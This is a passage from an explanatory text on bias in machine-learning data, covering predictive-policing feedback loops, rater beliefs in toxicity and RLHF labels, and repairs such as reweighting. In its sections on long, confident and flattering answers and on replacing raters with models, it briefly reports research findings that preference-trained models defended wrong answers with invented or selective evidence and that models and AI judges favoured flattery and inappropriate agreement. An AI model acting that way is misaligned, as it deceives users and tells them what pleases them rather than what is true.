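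These reports greatly weaken the loop. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the Oakland example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of the police, which is 3 points too high. If officers discover 6% of the recorded crimes, the area's share is about 57%, which is almost exactly right. But when the researchers simulated PredPol itself, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct share, even with many reported crimes.

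Police presence affects the records of some crimes more than others. Drug users rarely report themselves, so drug records depend heavily on where police look. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a Pittsburgh programme that chose to predict serious violence partly because reports of it depend less on police presence.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst selected them on the other days. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not arrests. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The areas the algorithm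 selected had about twice as many arrests as those the analyst selected, but they also had more crime.

In the trial, the algorithm did not noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests compared with human analysts. This does not show that either method was fair, since arrests could have been biased under both. The trial also did not test the loop in its most dangerous form, because the algorithm did not learn from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted for systems that do. Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had also worked on a 2015 study of predictive policing in Los Angeles and Kent. Several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

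Using reported crime can create a different bias. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district went to the police. Even without a feedback loop, predictions shifted away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts where people reported more. This error can leave people who distrust the police with too little protection, while arrest data are more likely to lead to too many patrols in their neighbourhoods.

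The loop does not always work against Black neighbourhoods. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, a simpler method that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. All three methods concentrated police in fewer places over time, and in some settings the extra police went to White neighbourhoods. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police numbers in five of the eight settings.

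The paper concludes that PredPol nevertheless amplified bias faster, but a hot-spot method had the fastest-growing racial gap in police numbers in most settings. The simulation also treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true ones, so it could not correct for crimes missing from the city's records. Like the urn model, it assumed that patrols do not prevent crime. If they do, crime should fall in heavily patrolled areas, which could slow the feedback loop.

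Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) found that PredPol's predictions disproportionately targeted these groups. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could uneven reporting, biased records from before the software arrived or real differences in crime. Evidence about where a system sends police therefore can't establish the cause by itself.

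Ensign and colleagues suggest a correction that works without changing the prediction software. Before retraining the model, the department should discard 90% of the crimes police discover in an area they visit 90% of the time, and 10% in an area they visit 10% of the time. In the simulations, this kept predictions close to the true crime rates. But the correction assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, and it would not remove bias in whom they choose to stop or arrest.

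Similar loops can form in lending and hiring. A lender whose model wrongly rejects most applicants from group B will collect few records of them repaying, so the training data for its next model will contain little evidence that the first model was wrong.

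## How raters' beliefs enter labels and preference data

Some labels record a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, while others record an opinion, such as whether a social media post is offensive. Opinion labels can be skewed even if every rater follows the instructions carefully, because careful people disagree. The same is true when raters compare a chatbot's answers.

### Where judgement enters

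A company that wants software to detect offensive posts has to hire raters, write instructions, choose a rating scale and decide what to do when raters disagree. Each of these choices affects the labels.

The choice of raters matters most on socially charged questions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews research linking ratings of offensive language to raters' gender, race, age and politics. In one study it cites, raters' moral values influenced these ratings more than their geographic or cultural background did. On less charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, raters' demographics often explain little of the variation in their ratings.

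Vague instructions leave raters to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each labelled the same 100 texts according to whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and labelled the texts again, and agreement rose to 0.64. Practice may explain some of the gain, but much of the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant.

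The rating scale limits what raters can express. Raters answering a yes-or-no question give a rude post and a threatening one the same label. A five-point scale lets them separate the two, but it also gives them more ways to disagree.

### Racist beliefs and toxicity labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied how raters' identities and beliefs affect toxicity labels. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American Language and five contained ordinary swearing. The raters also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

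| Posts | Rating | Correlation with racist-beliefs score |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Offensive | −0.51 |
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.57 |
| African American Language | Offensive | Not significant |
| African American Language | Racist | 0.09 |

Raters with higher racist-beliefs scores were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American Language racist. Based on squared correlations, these scores accounted for about a third of the variation in racism ratings of anti-Black posts but less than 1% of the variation in those of the dialect posts. The researchers were surprised that White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts.

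In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative raters found posts in African American Language more offensive and more racist, but racist beliefs did not significantly predict either rating. Some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, and conservative raters had objected more to swearing in the first study, so the dialect may not have caused the whole difference.

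Sap and colleagues then tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of other raters. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so it is only weak evidence that the detector had learned the first group's view. If a detector learned from such raters to score attacks on Black people too low and harmless posts by Black people too high, a website using it would leave up the attacks and remove the harmless posts.

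### What majority voting removes

Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose that 30% of possible raters consider a post offensive and the rest do not. With three randomly chosen raters, the chance that at least two consider it offensive is:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

| Raters per post | How often the 30% view wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% |
| 9 | 9.9% |

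If 30% of raters would label a post differently from the rest, assigning more raters to each post makes the minority view rarer in labels decided by majority vote. This is useful if the 30% misread the post, but harmful if they recognised an insult that the others missed.

Recruiting a representative pool does not solve the problem. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 13% of the raters were Black. If a developer drew panels of three at random from such a pool, Black raters would form a majority on fewer than 5% of them.

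Majority voting also discards how close the vote was, because a 3–2 split produces the same label as a 5–0 split. A developer can record the proportions instead, so that the post's label is 0.3. But a classifier that learns these proportions perfectly and removes only posts scoring above 0.5 will still follow the majority every time. The extra information helps only if the system uses it, for example by sending contested posts to a human moderator.

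### From comparisons to a reward model

Many chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model on example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers the raters prefer. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

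The reward model usually treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70% of raters prefer A, the scores that fit best differ by 0.85:

score of A − score of B = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

This step preserves the 70–30 split, but the next one can exaggerate it. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B become:

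new odds = original odds × e^(score difference / penalty strength)

Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start. It will then give A 70% of the time with a penalty strength of 1, 84% at 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1. Weakening the penalty has the same effect here as lowering the temperature, so a chatbot optimised hard for score will almost always give the majority's answer. Users want this if B is wrong, but not if the choice is a matter of taste.

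Some factual questions also have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Training that rewards only the more popular date would hide the other one.

Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three raters per prompt. Raters could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

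That figure does not show that the answers reflected different cultural views. Raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that most raters accepted. The study also did not train a reward model, and such a model could give two equally popular answers similar scores.

### How rater groups and voting rules change a model

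In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. The paper gives these differences as 18% and 44%, but those are differences in odds. If half of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. If half of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 59% of Black participants did.

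The researchers then trained seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. They mainly used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better-rated and worse-rated answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Training ratings compared | Quality scored | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
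| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The differences are small but statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini defined what counted as emotional awareness, so the results don't establish that White or liberal raters produce more emotionally aware chatbots. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned a different idea of emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers.

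The rating scale also affected toxicity, which fell by 0.242 after training on five-point ratings, 0.225 on three-point ratings and 0.198 on two-point ratings. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings rather than asking people to rate again. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may come partly from having less data.

The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect than any of the demographic comparisons:

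| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but their methods also gave the models different amounts of data. Keeping every rating produced about three times as many labels as voting, while the unanimity rule discarded most of the data because raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time. Averaging and voting are easier to compare because both produce one label per answer.

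Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage in this experiment. Each answer had only about three raters, who chose from five points, so ties were probably common. The researchers broke them at random, which may explain why voting did little better than picking one rating. The results favour averaging over voting when few raters use a five-point scale, but they do not show whether the trained models preserved minority views.

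### Long, confident and flattering answers

Raters seldom have time to check every claim in an answer, so they may rely on its length, format or tone. The preference for length can be very small. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

Training can turn a small preference into a large one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and others in which preference training greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers. It also cites work by Wen and others, who found that models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Raters approved of the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

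Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this kind of exaggeration in reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on the full collection chose the structured answer in 89.5% of specially written pairs of answers.

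Those two figures come from different pairs, so the gap between them is poor evidence of exaggeration. On the special pairs, the reward models' choices differed from most people's about 15% of the time for structure, but more than half the time for vague answers and unnecessary jargon. Across the five features tested, which also included length and flattery, the average correlation was +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to score answers higher for features that people slightly disliked.

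Flattery is harder to measure because agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to separate justified from unjustified agreement in three preference datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
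|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, as if they had written the requests | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where people clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Its voters are ordinary users of the site, who may have enjoyed hearing that they were right.

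The common claim that raters reward flattery is therefore too broad. But even when raters reward agreement because the user is right, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly when the user is wrong too.

### What experts notice

Experts can recognise a bad answer that sounds good. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers judged replies in supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the replies validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No expert thought this of replies that another expert considered dismissive.

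The 48% is a share of conversations, so the share of individual crowd workers who made this judgement could be much lower. Still, a chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to dismiss people politely. Including one expert in a panel of five would not prevent this under majority voting, because the other four could outvote the expert.

The right expert depends on the task and is not always the person with the most formal education. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics. A developer who needs to know whether a phrase is a threat or a song lyric may learn more from local young people than from a linguist, but those young people cannot be expected to notice a dangerous drug interaction.

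### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Reward models are trained on the assumption that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many do not. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had never considered, or changed their answers when the questions were reworded.

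Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated exactly the same chatbot answer more than once in PRISM, a public dataset with a 100-point scale. They sorted 44 inconsistent cases into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
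| Failure of the rating process | 4 | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person |

The researchers selected cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these cases do not show how common each kind is among all ratings. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, they compared harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and an equivalent request 0.

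The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The scale could explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

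Other researchers would attribute many of the same ratings to simple error. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, and note that some people rush to earn more. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks. But someone can pass a check and lose concentration later, and it is hard to tell from three ratings of "Hello" whether they were careless or had no opinion.

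A growing body of research treats raters' disagreement as information worth keeping. Some methods predict how each rater or group would respond instead of assuming one correct label. Sap and colleagues' results strongly support doing this for toxicity labels, because careless answers would not produce a correlation of −0.57 between raters' racist beliefs and their ratings.

The choice between these views matters because reward models can't distinguish a divided group from indecisive individuals. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer A and three always prefer B, while in another group all ten choose A 70% of the time. Both groups produce a score difference of 0.85. A chatbot that always gives A will repeatedly disappoint three people in the first group, but may not bother anyone in the second. Keeping the disagreement is useful for the first group, but may preserve only noise for the second.

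Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction. Averaging would not cancel out the resulting errors, just as it does not remove label bias. They propose ways to test this idea but have not yet done so.

### When a model replaces the raters

On some labelling tasks, recent language models agree with careful human readers about as well as those readers agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels from 13 models with their own labels on texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against their labels. In the other seven, the researchers' agreement was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.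 The researchers had not trained for the tasks or discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more.

The 165 crowd workers in the study agreed less with the researchers than recent models did. A developer with clear written rules may therefore get better labels from a model than from crowd workers. But the task was to sort political texts into categories, not to choose the better answer to a personal question. Models and people could also agree because they share a bias.

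AI raters can favor flattering answers more than people do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with such models would make flattery more of a problem.

The developer's instructions can also make a model agree inappropriately more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play down the same values. The researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

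Replacing people with one model also removes much of the variety in their judgements. With five human raters, a view held by 30% of the population wins a majority vote 16.3% of the time. If a model always gives the majority's view, the minority view never wins, even if the model is asked five times. Using several models may not help much. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which 21 models showed much less variation in preferences than 15,000 people in five countries.

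Labelling rules are easier to see and change when a model does the rating. A developer can rewrite the instructions, relabel the whole dataset and compare the results, which would be slow and expensive with human raters. Using a model gives more influence to the people who write its instructions and to those whose ratings were used to train it.

Some developers ask people to check a model's suggested labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers' labels on a subjective task shifted towards the suggestions they saw. Developers who want raters' independent opinions should therefore collect them before showing the model's suggestions.

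## How to tell which fault a dataset has and what repairs it

In Suresh and Guttag's hospital example, adding records of women improved the heart attack model but not the hiring model, because the hiring model's problem was biased scores. A developer who diagnoses the fault first can avoid a repair that will not work.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues, who found flipped labels more harmful than missing examples, also propose a Data Bias Profile, a set of three measures for diagnosing a dataset. A developer can calculate all three from the dataset alone, without a cleaner one for comparison.

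The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share, so it is negative when the disadvantaged group is larger. If the lender has 950 borrowers from group A, the advantaged group, and 50 from group B, the difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The separation difference looks for biased labels by comparing how well a model tells positives from negatives in each group. The lender trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to score some borrowers it held back from training. Suppose the scores are:

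| Group | Borrowers who repaid | Borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| B | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.2 |

The lender then pairs each borrower who repaid with each who defaulted, and counts how often the one who repaid has the higher score. Within group A, this is true of all nine pairs. Within group B, it is true of three out of four, or 0.75. The measure also uses mixed pairs. Group A's repayers outrank group B's defaulters in all six pairs, while group B's repayers outrank group A's defaulters in five out of six, or 0.83. The separation difference is the average of the two gaps:

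((1 − 0.75) + (1 − 0.83)) / 2 = 0.21

Label bias tends to raise this number. If clerks recorded some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, those borrowers would look like good risks but be labeled as bad ones, and the model would rank them wrongly.

The third measure is proxy strength. The lender trains another model to predict each borrower's group from the other inputs, then pairs people from different groups. If the model gives the member of group B the higher probability of belonging to B in 21 of the 24 pairs, the proxy strength is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5.

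Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by adding one fault at a time to their datasets. In nearly all of the datasets, each measure rose when they added the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly steady when they added the others. The exception was the reoffending data, where flipping labels barely raised the separation difference.

They also checked whether the profile could predict which repair would work. Removing the input most closely related to marital status greatly reduced unfairness in the income data, where proxies were strong, but removing the input most closely related to ethnicity hardly changed it in the employment data, where proxies were weak. Both results matched the profile's predictions, but the test covered only two datasets.

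### What the profile misses

The profile cannot detect a labeling fault that affects all groups equally. If clerks mislabel 20% of loans at random in both groups, the model gets worse at telling good loans from bad in each group, but the difference between the groups stays near zero.

A poor stand-in label can be even harder to spot, because a model may predict it well. The healthcare tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so its separation difference would probably have been small. The fault was using cost to represent medical need. Finding it took independent evidence about the patients' health, which a developer has to know to look for.

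A large separation difference does not prove that the labels are biased either. The recorded details may explain one group's outcomes better, as Chen and colleagues suspected for managers' pay. In a small test, the difference may also be due to chance. In the example, it would have been zero if the borrower from group B who scored 0.4 had scored 0.55.

The representation difference has to be judged against information from outside the dataset. A value of 0.90 is not concerning if group B makes up 5% of the people the lender serves, but it is concerning if group B makes up 30%. Ceccon and colleagues give no thresholds for any of the measures and consider them useful mainly for comparing datasets.

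### Testing by group

A developer should also measure a trained model's errors separately for each group, before and after any repair, because errors in one group can rise while overall accuracy barely changes. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated patients from two groups, trained models to predict an illness, and applied a common repair. In one setting, the repair raised the share of ill people in the minority group that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

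Overall accuracy barely moved because the repair shifted errors from the majority to the minority. Among 10,000 patients in this setting, 2,000 belong to the minority. The minority has 270 ill patients and the majority has 800. After the repair, the model missed about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority.

Testing by group takes more data than testing overall. Each simulated test set contained 3,000 patients, but only about 81 were ill members of the minority. With so few cases, the standard error of the share missed is about 5 percentage points:

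√(0.307 × 0.693 / 81) = 0.051

A hospital that ran one test of this size could miss a 6-point rise, although comparing both models on the same patients would make the rise easier to detect. Ionescu and colleagues were able to measure it precisely by repeating the simulation 3,000 times.

### Tracing an output to training documents

Web text seldom comes with labels or a record of the writer's group, so the profile is of little use for diagnosing a web corpus. If a language model repeats a false claim, its developer can instead look for the training documents from which the model learned it.

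The quickest method is to search for matching words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares a model's answer with its full training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, and shows documents that contain the same passages. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. This method requires access to the training data, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

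Searching for matching words can miss the source if the wording has changed. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on code passages of 7 tokens, but did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens once the researchers had renamed the variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, leaving short fragments that many documents shared.

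A match can also explain the wording of an answer without explaining its conclusion. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo 2 model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A low share is expected because decisions are short, but it means a word search has little text to use in tracing the decision.

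Influence methods are meant to find documents that affected an answer, even if they share no wording with it. They calculate how training on a document would change the model's parameters and whether that change would make the answer more likely. The only sure check is to retrain the model without the documents, which takes too much computation for a large model.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided that problem by training a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. They tested how well each influence method could find those documents. A method called TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, but the invented facts contained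 distinctive names that made the documents easy to find.

This is a serious weakness for diagnosing spam, since a false sales claim is likely to appear in many wordings. Yu and colleagues found that the methods were averaging a few informative words with many irrelevant ones. The usual calculation also shrinks the signal from words the model already predicts well. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, only 1% of that word's signal remains:

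1 − 0.99 = 0.01

Removing this effect and scoring only each document's most informative words raised the share of correct documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points depending on the method and dataset. These results come from a 4-billion-parameter model that learned the facts after pretraining. The change in the calculation also helped on a separate benchmark, but nobody has shown that it works equally well on facts spread across trillions of tokens.

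Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared influence methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler methods were sometimes competitive. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim about the data. A developer should therefore treat a document identified by one of these methods as a possible cause and test it, for example by removing similar documents and retraining a small model.

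### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Evidence to look for | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Its share is smaller than in the population served, and its errors fall as the developer adds examples | Collect more examples, or reweight existing ones |
| Biased labels or a poor stand-in | Independent evidence contradicts the labels more often for one group | Correct the labels, or predict something else |
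| Junk text | Many copied or reworded pages support a false claim | Remove duplicates, and give reliable sources more weight |
| Stereotypes | The output changes when only a name or pronoun changes | Add balanced or counterfactual examples |

### What reweighting can and cannot do

Reweighting makes some examples count for more in the average loss. The lender can make 50 borrowers from group B count as much as 950 from group A by giving each group B borrower a weight of 19. This can change what the model learns. In the earlier choice between two lending rules, a weight of about 2.7 is enough to make the program switch to the rule that suits group B.

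But the lender still knows only 50 people from group B. If 25 of them repaid, the weighted share is still one half:

(19 × 25) / (19 × 50) = 0.5

Statisticians measure how much information a weighted sample contains with its effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = (50 × 19)² / (50 × 19²) = 50

The standard error therefore stays at 0.071. With 950 real borrowers from group B it would be 0.016. If one of the 50 has a wrong label, that mistake now counts 19 times.

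Collecting more examples does add information, but it may not close the gap, as Chen and colleagues' income test suggested.

Ionescu and colleagues tested a different kind of reweighting, which uses the group and the label together:

weight = (group's share × label's share) / share of examples with both

In their simulation, 20% of patients belonged to the minority and 13.5% of those were ill, compared with 10% of the majority. Illness therefore affected 10.7% of everyone. An ill member of the minority had a weight of:

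(0.20 × 0.107) / (0.20 × 0.135) = 0.79

The weighting formula is meant to make illness equally common in both groups in the weighted data, which lowers predicted risk in whichever group has more illness. Here it made each ill member of the minority count for less than one person. The gap in missed cases between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more ill people in the minority.

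The same repair helped when the minority had less illness. When the minority's illness rate was 7%, the share of its ill members that the model missed fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's share rose by 2.0 points. The minority's share changed most in both cases because its illness rate was furthest from the overall rate.

All six types of model missed more cases in a minority with more illness, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. A decision tree had almost no gap before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points against the minority afterwards. In these simulations, the labels were perfectly accurate and the models could see each patient's group, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real hospital. If doctors had failed to record many of the minority's cases, its illness rate would look too low, and reweighting could partly correct the error.

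### Correcting labels and targets

When the label is a poor stand-in for what matters, the best repair is to predict something closer to it. In the healthcare case, a label combining health and cost removed most of the racial gap. Ceccon and colleagues recommend trying several labels and combining statistical checks with advice from people who know the field.

When the label is right but the records contain errors, a developer can estimate the damage by rechecking a random sample. Suppose a lender has 200 borrowers from group B, with 80 recorded as repaid and 120 as defaults. It investigates 30 of the defaults and finds that 5 were really repaid. That suggests 20 mistakes among the 120 defaults and 100 true repayments in total, so clerks mislabelled about 20% of repaid loans:

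20 / (80 + 20) = 0.2

If the errors are random within group B, the lender can correct the model's scores by dividing them by 0.8, so a score of 0.48 becomes 0.6. The estimate is rough, since a sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate from about 10% to 33%. If errors cluster among certain borrowers, the correction fails and the lender needs to relabel more of the records.

Relabelling will not help if the new raters share the old ones' beliefs. For opinion labels, such as whether a post is offensive, changing the raters may help more than rechecking their labels.

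### Removing copies and weighting sources

In the earlier supplement example, removing exact duplicates helped much less when the shops had published 20 reworded versions of their claim. To give the trial's result a probability of 0.9, the developer would have to count the trial 180 times as much as each sales page:

180 / (180 + 20) = 0.9

Training on the trial 180 times would risk the harm from repetition that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. It would be safer to remove most of the sales pages, or to treat all pages from one seller as a single source.

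Changing the mix of sources is a much less reliable way to reduce stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on Dolma, DCLM-Baseline and mixtures of the two. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence on one test, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Preference for stereotypes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
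| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Training on the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline produced a stronger preference than training on either corpus alone. Chance may explain much of this difference, since scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points across the ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting points. Every removal of an individual source from Dolma also had the side effect of increasing stereotyping about physical appearance on one test and about religion on another.

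### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with the group changed and everything else kept the same. If 300 sentences about engineers contain "he" and 40 contain "she", adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 340 of each kind. A model that matches the counts will then choose each pronoun half the time.

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) tested two ways of adding training examples for a text classifier that correctly classified about 98.6% of male examples and 91.3% of female ones. Adding pronoun-swapped sentences reduced the gap from 7.2 points to 0.7, partly because the model got worse on male examples. Accuracy was then about 96% for each gender, and overall accuracy fell to 95.6%. Using a language model to help create the new examples left a larger gap, 1.9 points, but gave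 the best overall accuracy.

Simply swapping gendered words can produce false or odd sentences, such as "he gave birth to twins". It can also leave clues to the original gender, as when "she" becomes "he" in a sentence about Julia but the name stays the same. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) proposes taking the surrounding text into account. Swapping is harder in languages such as Italian, where adjectives and participles also change with gender.

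### Predicting what a change in data will do

Developers mostly choose these repairs by trial and error. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a June 2026 position paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that researchers still cannot predict which change in training data will produce the behaviour a developer wants. Researchers can predict a language model's average loss quite well from its size and the computing power used to train it, but they have no equally reliable method for predicting bias.

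The paper gives the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it. Matching that share in the training images is not enough, because models can amplify a skew. Suppose a generator doubles every departure from an even split. If women make up 40% of a profession, training on images with 40% women would produce 30% in the output, and the developer would need 45% in the training images to get 40%. But no one can yet predict how much a new model will amplify a skew, or whether the amplification will stay the same after the data changes.

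Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that classifiers amplify bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the category the model should predict. This finding could help developers predict when a model will amplify bias, but it comes from simple, controlled settings. In a language model, each training stage could increase or reduce a skew, and text used late in training has more influence than text used early.

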